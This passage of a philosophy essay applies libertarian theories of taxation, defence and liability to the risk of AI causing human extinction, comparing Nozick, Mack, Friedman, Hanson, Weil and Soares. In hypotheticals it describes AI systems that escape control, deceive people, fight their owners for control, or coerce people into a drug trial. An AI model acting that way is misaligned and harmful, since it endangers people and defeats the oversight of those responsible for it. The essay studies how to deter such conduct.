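Suppose a programme of AI inspections costs $10 billion a year and reduces everyone's chance of being killed by 1 in 10,000. If a life is worth ten million dollars, the programme is worth $1,000 to each person, or $8 trillion to the world, and it costs $1.25 a head. Yet a person who cares only about their own safety gains by contributing only if

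q × $1,000 > $1.25

where q is the chance that their payment decides whether the programme goes ahead. That chance would have to be more than 1 in 800, and among billions of possible contributors it is far smaller. So nearly everyone could want the programme and still leave it unfunded.

### Mack's case for making people pay

Nozick thought taxing earnings was morally on a par with forced labour. Mack thinks Nozick's own principles allow some taxation. In *Nozickian arguments for the more-than-minimal state* (2011), he defends a state that only protects rights but makes at least some of the people it protects pay for that protection.

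Mark Friedman's post quotes the central premise, which Mack calls the "anti-paralysis" postulate. Under this postulate, people working out exactly what rights forbid should avoid any version that would systematically stop everyone from exercising those rights. Mack applies it first to trivial risks, which rights must permit for people to act at all, and then to free riders. If a right to one's money meant that nobody could be made to contribute to defence, people might be unable to defend any of their rights, including the right to their money.

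Mack limits what the state may give in return for taxes, so that his reasoning does not also justify taxes for hospitals or museums. A tax crosses a boundary, so "the compensation must consist in the prevention of boundary crossing". The state may take $100 from a baker if doing so spares him worse violations of his rights, but it may not repay him in museum tickets. If Mack is right, the government does not need a catastrophe exception to tax the baker to pay for AI inspectors. His argument offers less support for conscripting a security engineer, who could lose much more than he gained.

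In *Libertarianism* (2018), Mack gives a later version of the argument that compares the taxpayer to an unconscious patient. A surgeon may operate without the patient's consent because getting it is not feasible, and the state cannot feasibly get consent from millions of potential free riders. The Mises Institute, which promotes Rothbard's ideas, objects to this comparison in *Why “Public Goods” Don’t Justify Taxation*, arguing that the surgeon may operate because the patient would probably want it. The surgeon would have to leave her alone if she had refused in advance, and some taxpayers, who are conscious, do refuse consent.

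This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't distinguish between different reasons for refusing to pay. A woman who would gladly pay $1.25 if everyone else had to pay as well does not object to being protected. Mack's argument gives her a stronger reason to accept the tax than it gives a man who objects to buying the protection because he believes AI is harmless.

The article also raises a difficulty that Mack acknowledges. Tax assessors would have to know how much protection is worth to each person. In the example, their $1,000 estimate of the benefit could be several hundred times too high and the tax would still leave people better off, but a programme that cost each person $900 would leave almost no room for error.

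Mark Friedman accepts taxes for protection but thinks Mack's argument covers too much. He says police can ignore calls from people who have not paid, so the free-rider problem arises for national defence but not for ordinary law enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that non-payers still benefit when police reduce crime in their neighbourhood. A fraud committed with a chatbot resembles a burglary, but an escaped AI system or an engineered plague resembles a nuclear attack, so protection from the worst AI dangers is a public good even on Mark Friedman's view.

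A state's right to collect a tax may not give people a duty to pay it. *Political Authority and the Minimal State* (Wendt 2016) argues that a minimal state can tax people without violating their rights, but treats its authority to impose duties on them as a separate problem. A woman fleeing a killer may be justified in taking a stranger's car even though the stranger has no duty to hand over the keys. If taxes for AI safety were similar, the state could justifiably take the money, but people would not wrong the state by hiding it.

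### Ball on attackers who use AI

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball applies the defence argument directly to AI. He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive algorithms and algorithmic pricing, but he makes one exception, for extremely damaging events caused by people who misuse AI. He says that existing systems might already let attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a similar problem soon.

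Ball argues that the state must be involved in managing catastrophic risks from AI because national defence is "a key pillar of why we have a state to begin with". His other three reasons are that catastrophes are very bad, that the damage could exceed everything a company owns, and that security agencies will step in anyway and may try to monopolise AI.

Ball, who is sceptical of existential risk and opposes pauses, does not extend the argument to extinction caused by AI itself. He wants regulation that would create private institutions to stand between the government and frontier developers.

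When someone misuses AI, the defence argument clearly justifies acting against the attacker. A terrorist who shuts down a hospital with an AI model's help is as much an aggressor as one who plants a bomb, and the state may stop him. On Mack's view, it may also tax people to strengthen the hospital's computers or to pay detectives. None of these measures coerces a developer, though. A country at war may shoot down enemy bombers, but that does not give it a right to license every engineer who publishes a paper on wings. Ball needs a further reason to justify regulating the company that made the terrorist's model. His point about damage that exceeds a company's assets is more useful here than his point about defence.

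Protecting people from violence does not always involve fighting an attacker, and there may be none if control of an AI system is lost. When a tiger escapes from a private zoo, police may shoot it, although the tiger bears nobody malice and its owner never wanted it to get out. Nozick's innocent threat at the well is a similar case. Ball doubts that an AI will kill everyone, but he does not say that preventing it would fall outside the state's proper role. Someone who shared his view of the state but thought loss of control was likely could consistently count protection against it as defence.

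### The asteroid that violates no rights

Libertarians have argued about whether the government may tax people to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, a disaster that nobody would cause. In *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), the legal scholar Sasha Volokh thought the American constitution allowed such a tax but suspected that morality did not. In his view, the state may violate rights, for instance by taxing people, to prevent larger violations of rights. This justifies taxes for police, courts and the army, but not for asteroid defence, because an asteroid violates nobody's rights.

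The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested the asteroid case to Volokh to show that his view was absurd, but Volokh was inclined to accept the conclusion. He allowed one exception, which was that if news of the asteroid would cause widespread looting, the state could tax people to stop the asteroid and so prevent the looting. The exception would not apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid. Volokh admitted that his position made him uncomfortable.

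AI differs from the asteroid because people build it. If premise 2 is true, a developer who releases a system that escapes and kills people has violated the victims' rights. Volokh's theory would then allow taxes to prevent the release. It would also allow taxes to fight the system after it escaped, even if its developers were dead, just as the state may disarm a bomb whose maker has died.

The theory has a strange consequence for pandemics. Suppose a virus is spreading and nobody knows whether it came from a bat or from a careless laboratory. Under Volokh's reasoning, the state could tax people to stop it only if it came from the laboratory, although the victims would die in the same way. This may be a reason to reject the theory, but a libertarian who accepts it can still support taxes to prevent an AI disaster.

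David Friedman also imagines an asteroid that will destroy the world unless someone steals a $100 piece of equipment from its rightful owner, who is old, tired of life and not very fond of other people. Being killed by an asteroid is not coercion, so minimising coercion cannot justify the theft. Friedman says he would steal the equipment anyway, because he gives individual rights great but not infinite value.

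Another of Friedman's examples shows that the presence of a human wrongdoer does not settle whether bystanders must help. A madman is about to shoot into a crowd, and the only way to stop him is to take a rifle belonging to a misanthrope who has always refused to lend it. The madman is about to violate rights, but under libertarian rights theory as Friedman understands it, nobody may take the rifle. Friedman finds himself hoping that someone will take it while disapproving of whoever does. A strict believer in side constraints would similarly object to taxing the baker to stop a reckless AI developer, because the baker did not create the danger.

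The table compares these views, leaving aside any catastrophe exception. The last column assumes that a developer violates people's rights if its system escapes and kills them.

| View | May the state tax people to stop an asteroid? | To stop an AI disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Rothbard | No | No |
| Nozick | No | No, but it may sell protection |
| Volokh | Probably not | Yes |
| Mack | Apparently not | Yes |
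| Mark Friedman | Apparently yes | Yes |

Mark Friedman's answer differs because his principle concerns what people need to act as rational agents. He thinks everyone must contribute to a programme that is necessary for rational agency, if it shares the benefits and burdens fairly. He allows taxes for defence but not for basic scientific research. He does not discuss asteroids in the post, but an impact that killed everyone would end rational agency as surely as an invasion.

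### Private defence against one reckless developer

Anarchists think people would still have protection without a state. Rothbard expected competing firms to sell protection and to agree on courts for settling disputes. According to Mack, both Rothbard and Nozick allow law-abiding firms to suppress "outlaw" firms that sell protection to criminals. A developer that violated other people's rights therefore could not gain immunity by hiring guards for its data centre.

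The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anarchist Roy Childs and Mack for the objection that the firms in Nozick's story might keep competing too much for their network to count as a state. Such a network could still agree to forbid dangerous training runs.

But preventing an AI disaster is harder than preventing most crimes. A firm that stops 99 out of 100 burglars is doing very well, but if any one of 100 developers could cause extinction, a network that stopped 99 of them might still fail completely. The firms would also have to agree on which projects were dangerous. If one firm sincerely believed its client's model was safe, the others would have to let the training continue or fight. Under Rothbard's requirement of an overt threat, they would have to wait. Firms with a looser rule could act earlier, but they could be confident of winning only if they were much stronger than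 the firm protecting the developer, and they would then be behaving much like Nozick's dominant firm.

David Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem" for anarchists and considers several ways to pay for it without taxes. One is a contract under which each person pays only if everybody else signs. He gives the example of a dam that would protect a valley from floods. A farmer who grows rice might welcome floods, so the dam's builder has to leave him out of the contract. When wheat farmers learn this, they pretend to be interested in growing rice so that they can avoid paying too. In a whole country, a single secret supporter of a foreign power could block the contract by refusing to sign. A single developer could likewise block a contract not to build dangerous AI if it needed every developer's signature.

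Friedman also rejects a proposal for insurance companies to finance defence with the money it would save them on claims, because a rival that spent nothing on defence could charge less and its customers would be just as safe. He is more hopeful about donations and a sense of obligation like the one that makes people tip taxi drivers they will never see again. Using figures from about 1970, he puts all tips in the United States at roughly $2 billion a year and the cost of a minimal national defence at $20 billion to $40 billion.

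A good is easier to fund voluntarily when it is worth much more than it costs, because the organisers can raise enough money even if many of the people who benefit don't contribute. Friedman estimated that defence was worth about ten times its cost. The AI inspections in the example are worth 800 times their cost, so in this respect they would be easier to fund than defence.

The Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*, a reply to an economist who had ridiculed Volokh, describes how voluntary pledges might pay for protection from an asteroid. People would each pledge $100 to whichever company removed the danger, payable if 95% of a listed group of astronomers and physicists agreed that it had succeeded. If 100 million people took part, the prize would be $10 billion. Investors would choose which attempts to back, and social pressure would discourage free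 riders.

That sum would pay for a year of the AI inspections. But a prize is better suited to deflecting an asteroid, because astronomers can tell when the asteroid will miss Earth. Nobody could declare the AI problem solved, because another developer might start a dangerous project the following year. If the organisers instead used the fund to pay developers to stop, they would encourage others to start dangerous projects to be bought out.

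Friedman accepts that voluntary defence might fail. If it did, he would keep a tax-funded government for that one purpose, while still regarding it as a "criminal organization". He compares it to bandits who sometimes rob the villages in their territory but keep worse bandits away. An anarchist who was convinced that AI might kill everyone, and that no private arrangement could prevent it, could likewise tolerate a government's AI inspectors while still regarding the government as criminal.

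### Developers in other countries

A state that stopped every dangerous project on its own territory would still leave its people exposed to foreign ones. On a natural-rights view, whether a developer violates the rights of the people it endangers does not depend on its nationality. Its government's independence does not protect the developer either. Friedman argues that a nation's independence means only that its people's rulers live nearby, not that its people are free.

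Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) notes that protection from an asteroid benefits all of humanity, so countries can free ride as well as individuals. One country may still gain by paying for AI safety alone. If the inspections are worth $1,000 to each person, a country of 340 million gains $340 billion from a programme that costs $10 billion, even if no other country contributes. But it cannot make foreign companies submit to inspection just by paying for the programme.

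Under a treaty, each government could restrain its own developers. If a government may already stop a training run that violates rights, it may also promise other governments that it will do so. But a treaty cannot authorise a government to violate rights. If a company has a right to buy chips under Nozick's further-decision test, it keeps that right even if a hundred governments agree to ban the purchase.

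Friedman's main worry about alliances is that they involve helping oppressive governments. The United States promised to defend the Shah of Iran against a Soviet invasion, but it also armed and trained his secret police. An AI treaty with a dictatorship might require nothing worse than inspections of large data centres. But if the dictator asked for surveillance equipment in return, a government that supplied it would share responsibility for how he used it.

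Friedman considers nuclear retaliation as an alternative to alliances, but it kills people who are no more to blame for their government than the Shah's subjects were for his. He points out that "the Russians" are not a person who can be guilty of an attack. He compares a country that defends itself in this way to a man who is attacked in a crowd and shoots back, knowing that he may hit bystanders. It seems unfair to harm them in his defence, but also unfair to require him to stand there and die. Friedman says that if a country may never impose such harm, its only libertarian foreign policy is surrender.

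By Nozick's reasoning about pre-emptive attack, a state may use force against a foreign developer that is about to start a dangerous enough process. Sabotaging the developer's computers would mostly harm the developer, but bombing its building could kill the cleaners and might start a war.

Suppose a foreign training run carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and bombing the data centre would remove that risk but carry a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. If everyone were equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in the war would be

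0.01 × (1 ÷ 8) = 0.00125

or 1 in 800, which is higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the AI. A threshold that condemned the training run would condemn the bombing too. The government could not avoid this by saying that a war would depend on the other side's decision to retaliate, since the further-decision test protects only acts that would otherwise be harmless.

Friedman objects to intervening abroad on the practical ground that governments do it badly. The United States went to war with Japan partly to defend China, spent the next thirty years defending Japan and other countries from China, and then discovered that China was a natural ally against the Soviet Union. Judging a foreign AI model would be at least as difficult. METR had doubts even about Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company.

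He adds that intervening countries often lose because the dispute matters more to the other side, as it did to the Vietnamese. A government that saw AI as essential to its survival might likewise accept losses that its attackers would not. But if the danger is extinction, that government's own people are also at risk, so convincing evidence that a model might escape would give it a reason of its own to stop the training. Few governments have such a reason to give up territory when a foreign power asks them to.

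## Charging developers for the risk of extinction

A state that has no right to ban a dangerous AI project, or cannot enforce a ban, might still charge the developer for the risk. Economists call such a risk an externality, meaning a cost that falls on outsiders and is not included in the price. They usually object to externalities on grounds of efficiency, because people make and buy too much of a product when its price leaves out some of its costs. Most libertarians do not think the state may use force merely to make markets more efficient, so they need another reason to charge for the risk.

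### Pollution and property rights

Nozick found such a reason in a few pages on pollution. He imagined a noisy air service that lowers the value of homes near an airport. He thought it should continue only if the passengers would be willing to pay enough to cover the neighbours' losses, and that it was fairest for the passengers to actually pay. The airline could soundproof the houses and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. An economist concerned only with efficiency could approve of the flights if the gains exceeded the losses, even if the neighbours received no compensation.

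When pollution costs each victim a lot, the victims can sue. But if a factory does twenty cents' worth of damage to every person in the United States, nobody will go to court, even though the damage now totals about $68 million. Nozick blamed this sort of pollution on the cost of going to court, which keeps victims from enforcing the property rights they already have, rather than on private property, which people often blame. He suggested letting any law firm sue on behalf of the public, pay a share of the money to everyone who claimed one, and keep the rest. He offered this to show that some such institution could work, and encouraged cleverer people to improve on it.

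Someone exposed to a serious risk from AI has much more at stake than twenty cents. If a life is worth ten million dollars, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000, which is well worth suing over. But courts normally compensate people only for injuries they have already suffered.

Nozick also considered whether people may take risks when they could not afford to pay for the harm that might result. Forbidding every uninsured risk would leave people much less free, although most of the forbidden acts would have hurt nobody. But he also asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" For most activities, people can avoid this dilemma by buying insurance, but an AI developer cannot buy a policy that would pay for human extinction.

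### Why ordinary lawsuits are not enough

Someone hurt by an AI system in the United States would usually have to prove that the developer was negligent. As the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a court deciding whether a driver was negligent considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, an AI company that had carried out the usual safety tests would probably escape liability, even if those tests were inadequate. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

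Strict liability could not be enforced after extinction, since no plaintiffs or courts would remain. It also works badly for smaller disasters. If damages were $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. The company would lose no more money if its model killed a million people, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the other 900,000 deaths. Insurance raises the limit only a little. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths.

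A charge for extinction therefore has to be collected before extinction happens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two developers, proposes that a company deposit money before deploying a system and forfeit it if it deploys the system without an independent safety certificate. In the model, the larger the deposit, the more valuable a system has to be before the leading company gains by rushing to release it.

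### Soares and apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, proposed in 2023 that developers buy "apocalypse insurance". He argued that someone who takes a huge risk, keeps the gains and leaves others with the losses is in effect stealing from them, so the people who punish thieves should also stop anyone from taking risks they cannot cover.

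When Soares described the idea, people objected that an insurer would sell such a policy very cheaply because it would never have to pay out. He answered that the developer must pay everyone at risk before taking the risk. This resembles Nozick's option of paying everyone exposed to a risk, whether or not harm follows. Soares would like large prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to help set the amount. He imagines that people could enforce payment without violence by refusing to trade with any company that did not pay.

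Soares describes the arrangement as a trade, and normally either side may refuse a trade. If a market or a court fixes the price and people have to accept it, the developer is buying something its owners have not agreed to sell. If people may refuse, any one person can stop the project. Soares does not choose between these versions, and he says he is not offering a complete scheme.

Soares nevertheless advocates a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states. He would prefer the payments but does not think humanity is organised enough to arrange them. Alliances between states have at least had some success in controlling nuclear weapons. He turned to governments as a last resort, after years of technical research on AI safety had made too little progress, and he does not expect governments to succeed either.

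This is more consistent than it may sound, because if a developer may impose a risk only by paying for it, and cannot pay, then others may stop it. But a general shutdown would also stop any developer whose project was safe enough that it could pay, and Soares's argument about theft gives no reason to do that.

### Hanson's liability for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about AI than Soares and wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. His proposal, *Foom Liability*, is named after a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that for each such disaster there should be many near misses, in which a system tries to escape and fails, or escapes but cannot do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also take care to avoid the disaster.

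He would make owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and calculate what they owe as

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a minimum sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, had a negligent owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, or stole other people's property.

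Suppose legislators set M at $1 million and F at 3. A system that did $10 million of harm would cost its owner $11 million with no warning signs, $891 million with four, and about $72 billion with all eight. Because of M, the owner would pay even if the measurable harm was close to zero. If a court found two of the signs in the Medicare breach, for instance that the system was an agent and that it took files belonging to others, OpenAI would owe $9 million.

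Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who expect AI to cause human extinction, said the scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Weil is less convinced by the formula. He told AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that several of the signs are matters of degree and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally. For example, a court would still have to decide whether a system that made a small change to its own code had "improved itself", and a finding that it had would triple the amount the developer owed.

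### Fines and bounty hunters

Hanson had earlier designed a system for punishing crime in general. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, he proposed that everyone carry insurance against fines of at least a few million dollars, and that private bounty hunters collect the evidence and earn a reward for each conviction. The legal system would set both the fine and the reward. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, he gave a rule for the fine:

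fine = social harm ÷ chance of being caught + enforcement costs

If a crime does $1 million of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4 million plus the cost of enforcement.

A project called Extinction Bounties would use this system only against technologies that could end civilisation, because it considers such relentless enforcement too harsh for everyday offences. The project's *The Goal* describes fines on companies and their employees for training models more powerful than any that already exist. Whoever exposed the work first would collect the bounty, so engineers could not trust their colleagues to stay quiet. Insurers would audit their customers to avoid paying the fines. Anyone who could not pay would go to jail.

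Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* calculates the bounty by multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people and by the probability of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean a bounty of $82 billion. The project concedes that few people or companies could pay this, and suggests that $1 million per person per day would be enough to deter talented engineers, since they could easily find other work. An earlier sketch of the idea, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, describes a hypothetical in which Arkansas starts with $1,000.

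Fines of this sort would make it impossible for anyone to continue, whereas Nozick's airline may keep flying if it pays its neighbours. The fines are therefore not really a price for taking a risk, and a libertarian would have to justify them in the same way as a ban. Libertarians would also be alarmed that *The Goal* would leave the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy", since people could lose everything they own for breaking a rule whose meaning they had to guess.

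Hanson noticed that a bounty hunter who sees a crime coming has a reason to wait until it happens and then claim the reward. Waiting a day may do no harm if the crime is starting a training run, but the hunter might wait too long if the model could escape during training. A hunter might also accept money from the offender to keep quiet. Extinction Bounties proposes paying the fine to the hunter, who would then have less to gain from such a deal.

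### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil also wants to charge developers after near misses, but he would base the amount on the catastrophe that might have happened. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines a company whose AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would receive $100,000 for the injury and $20 million in punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

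In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (Cp ÷ Ct) × (Ep ÷ Ea)

N is the expected cost of the disasters that nobody could collect damages for, here $2 billion. Cp is the plaintiff's own loss, and Ct is the total loss that the developer should have expected from accidents small enough to compensate. Ep measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent the catastrophe, and Ea is the average of that measure across all such accidents. Ep is 1 if a precaution that halved the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. If Ea is 1, an Ep of 0.2 would reduce the participant's award from $20 million to $4 million.

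The figures in the drug example assume that the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the accident had only a one in ten chance of happening, a company that would owe $2 billion afterwards would expect to pay just $200 million. To make the company expect to pay the full $2 billion, the jury would have to award ten times as much, $200 million to each participant and $20 billion in all. That total is twice the largest insurance policy Weil thinks is usually available.

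Weil recognises that his scheme needs near misses to be common. If there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, he writes, courts can use punitive damages to charge developers for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss. Extinction would cost about $80 quadrillion at $10 million a life. With insurance limited to $10 billion, charging developers for the whole risk would take eight million near misses per extinction. Even if companies could insure themselves for $1 trillion, it would take 80,000. Weil's scheme could make developers much more careful, but it is very unlikely to make them pay the full cost of risking extinction.

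Companies could also train their models to avoid small, visible misbehaviour without reducing the risk that they cause a disaster. Weil's formula would discourage this only if juries could tell which precautions reduced that risk. The law is another obstacle, because American courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. They are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's loss, such as the multiple of 200 in the drug example.

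### Taxes and compulsory insurance

The standard economic remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which is equal to the harm an activity does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys taxes on AI companies' profits, services and particular activities, and lists the difficulty of measuring the harm as one of the problems. Weil supports carbon taxes because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. Two AI models of the same size, however, may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one.

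Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that insurers would judge the risk more honestly than auditors the developers choose, because the insurers' own money would be at stake. For disasters too large for an ordinary policy, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs.

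An insurer has no money at stake in extinction, because it would never pay the claim. Competing insurers would offer to cover the risk for almost nothing unless the state fixed a minimum premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that for existential risks the premium is effectively a Pigouvian tax. If the insurer kept that premium, it would collect a large sum for a risk that everyone else bears.

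California's law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, is much more modest. It requires large companies to report risks and safeguards but does not focus on liability for harm, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tenth of the value usually assigned to one life.

### Who should receive the money

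Developers or their insurers would pay under every scheme, but the money would go to different people.

| Scheme | Who is paid | When | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance | Everyone at risk | Before the developer takes the risk | Ideally, prediction markets |
| Foom liability | Victims of a near miss, and a wider group | After a near miss | Legislators, with courts counting warning signs |
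| Extinction Bounties | Whoever exposes the developer | After a conviction | The law that creates the offence |
| Weil's punitive damages | Victims of a near miss | After a near miss | Juries |

Who receives the fine need not matter to someone who wants only to deter dangerous work, but it should matter a great deal to someone who thinks the developer has violated people's rights. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces such bounties partly to the libertarian Randy Barnett, who thought that criminals owe a debt to their victims. A bounty hunter who exposes a secret training run is usually no more a victim than anyone else, so that debt gives the hunter no special claim to the money.

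The participants in Weil's drug trial would collect $2 billion for a danger they shared with the rest of humanity. Hanson later added to his proposal that part of the money should go to a much more diffuse recipient, which is closer to what a rights theorist would want. But $2 billion divided among eight billion people is 25 cents each, and sending each payment could cost more than that. Nozick faced the same problem with pollution, and proposed letting the lawyers keep whatever nobody claimed. A libertarian could accept Weil's awards on similar grounds, as a reward for bringing a case that nobody else would find worthwhile.

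### From $100 billion a year to $4 trillion

One of Soares's readers worked out what apocalypse insurance might cost. The reader took the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and valued the world at 20 times its annual output. Spread over 77 equal payments, the charge came to about $100 billion a year. World output has since grown to roughly $120 trillion, and 74 years remain, so the same method now gives

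0.0038 × 20 × $120 trillion ÷ 74 ≈ $123 billion a year

As the reader acknowledged, this ignores the value of people's lives. If each of eight billion lives is worth ten million dollars, the charge becomes

0.0038 × 8 billion × $10 million ÷ 74 ≈ $4.1 trillion a year

The industry would have to pay every person on Earth about $510 a year. The table shows how the yearly charge changes with the probability of extinction by 2100.

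| Chance of extinction | World valued at 20 years' output | Lives valued at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $32 million | $1.1 billion |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 0.38% | $123 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| 1% | $324 billion | $10.8 trillion |
| 10% | $3.2 trillion | $108 trillion |

If the risk of extinction is 10%, developers would owe nine-tenths of everything the world produces. The charge would work as a ban, which is roughly what Soares intends when he tells companies to stop unless they can pay. If the risk were one in a million, a large company could pay the whole charge without much trouble. Equal payments also assume that the risk is spread evenly over the century. If most of the risk falls in the next ten years, most of the money is due now.

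The ten-million-dollar figure comes from American safety policy. The economist Charles Jones (2025) uses it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to argue that an average American would give up $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. People in poorer countries cannot pay as much. If the value of a life is proportional to national income, the world average is closer to $1.8 million, and the charge at 0.38% falls to around $700 billion a year. Scaling the value of a life by income makes sense as a forecast of what people would spend on their safety, but it is harder to defend as a theory of rights, because a developer could save money by endangering the poor.

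In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that people value preventing extinction at the sum of what their individual lives are worth. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, and that this reduced the chance of a strike that would wipe out the American population by 12 in a million over ten years. That implies a value of about $750,000 per life, compared with Jones's $7.5 million. Using her figure to price AI risk would therefore cut the charge by nine-tenths.

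That evidence is more relevant to government budgets than to rights. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to understand. The amount taxpayers spend to avoid a natural danger also does not show how much compensation they would accept from a company that wanted to endanger them.

### No agreed probability

The charge is proportional to the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree widely. Prediction markets would not resolve this disagreement, because nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on extinction. Traders therefore have little reason to make one, and the market price would be too low.

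Weil replies that every policy, including doing nothing, depends on some estimate of the risk. He thinks liability requires less knowledge than detailed safety rules, because a regulator has to know both how large the danger is and what companies should do about it. A jury would also know how a particular system had failed. He doesn't expect juries to be accurate, but thinks they will give companies the right incentives as long as their errors are not biased in one direction.

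This is a good argument about incentives, but it is less persuasive about justice. If one jury makes a harmless company pay ten times too much and another makes a reckless company pay a tenth of what it should, the errors do not cancel out for either company. Nozick objected to treating separate people's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, and the same objection applies to the owners of the two companies.

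*foom liability*, a reply to Hanson, avoids some of the difficulty by proposing a much smaller requirement. Its author first thought Hanson's scheme would amount to a near-total ban, but came to prefer it to a pause. The reply would require the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Choosing such a figure does not require estimating the chance of extinction, so the insurance does not charge developers for that risk.

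### People who would refuse any payment

Another of Soares's readers would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that with $50 million in the bank, no amount would be enough. A single rich person like this could make the developer's project impossible, since the developer has to pay everyone at once.

The reader's example also shows why multiplying ten million dollars by a large probability can mislead. Economists infer the value of a life largely from how people respond to small risks. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may want far more than $1 million to accept a 1 in 10 chance, and would probably not accept certain death for $10 million. The table's figures for a 10% risk are therefore likely to be too low, even for people who would accept that risk for money.

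A court could solve the problem of refusals by setting a price and making everyone accept it. A believer in side constraints would object that the developer would then be crossing people's boundaries without their consent, for profit or to benefit others. This objection is weaker when the risk is as small as that from passing aircraft than when a company could pay to impose a 10% chance of death on someone who had refused.

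### Paying with a share of the future

Developers might offer to pay out of the wealth AI will create. Soares would allow this in part, but he doubts that the future of the universe belongs to the developers, and he questions whether they should count gains that a safer company would have delivered a little later. The reader who calculated the $100 billion charge thought this loophole would make the plan almost worthless. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the universe and give away 90% could promise to give away 91% instead and carry on as before. But if the company is not allowed to pay this way, the charge might prevent a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

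One way to test such promises is to make the developer give people something they can sell today. A right to damages after extinction is worthless, but a share in the company's profits has value because it pays out if people survive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion divided all its shares equally among everyone alive. Each person would receive $125 in shares. At $10 million a life, that would pay for a risk of 1 in 80,000, about a three-hundredth of the superforecasters' estimate. If investors believed the company would give people most of the universe, they would bid up the price of the shares, and the company could pay for a larger risk.

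### Inventing externalities

Soares's argument also drew the complaint that anyone could justify restricting other people's liberty by calling their behavior an externality. One reader imagined someone forbidding homosexual activity because God might punish the whole city. Others replied that the claim about divine punishment is false, whereas the harm from pollution is real, and that courts exist to settle disagreements about cause and effect.

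Some effects on other people give them no right to payment. Nozick noted that an act can't be forbidden just because it makes others worse off, and that the question of forbidding it arises only if it crosses the boundary of their rights. A writer who offends her readers owes them nothing, and neither does a baker who takes customers from a rival. If AI systems gradually earned all the world's income by being better at every job, the people left with nothing would have no claim either. One reader regarded this as a reason to reject libertarianism.

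Nozick's condition does not exclude a risk of being killed, because that risk concerns a boundary, but the condition leaves the problem of tiny risks unsolved. By the first reader's method, anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, a result that made the reader suspect a mistake. Valuing each life at $10 million raises that charge to $43 million. An official could put almost any scientist out of work by alleging a risk that small, which the scientist would find very hard to disprove.

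The same risk costs each person forty cents in total, twice the sum in Nozick's pollution example. People who accept small risks from one another's cars and chimneys have little reason to demand that a physicist pay them forty cents. At a risk of 0.38%, the cost is $38,000 per person, and no ordinary activity imposes a cost close to that on strangers.

### Paying for safety research

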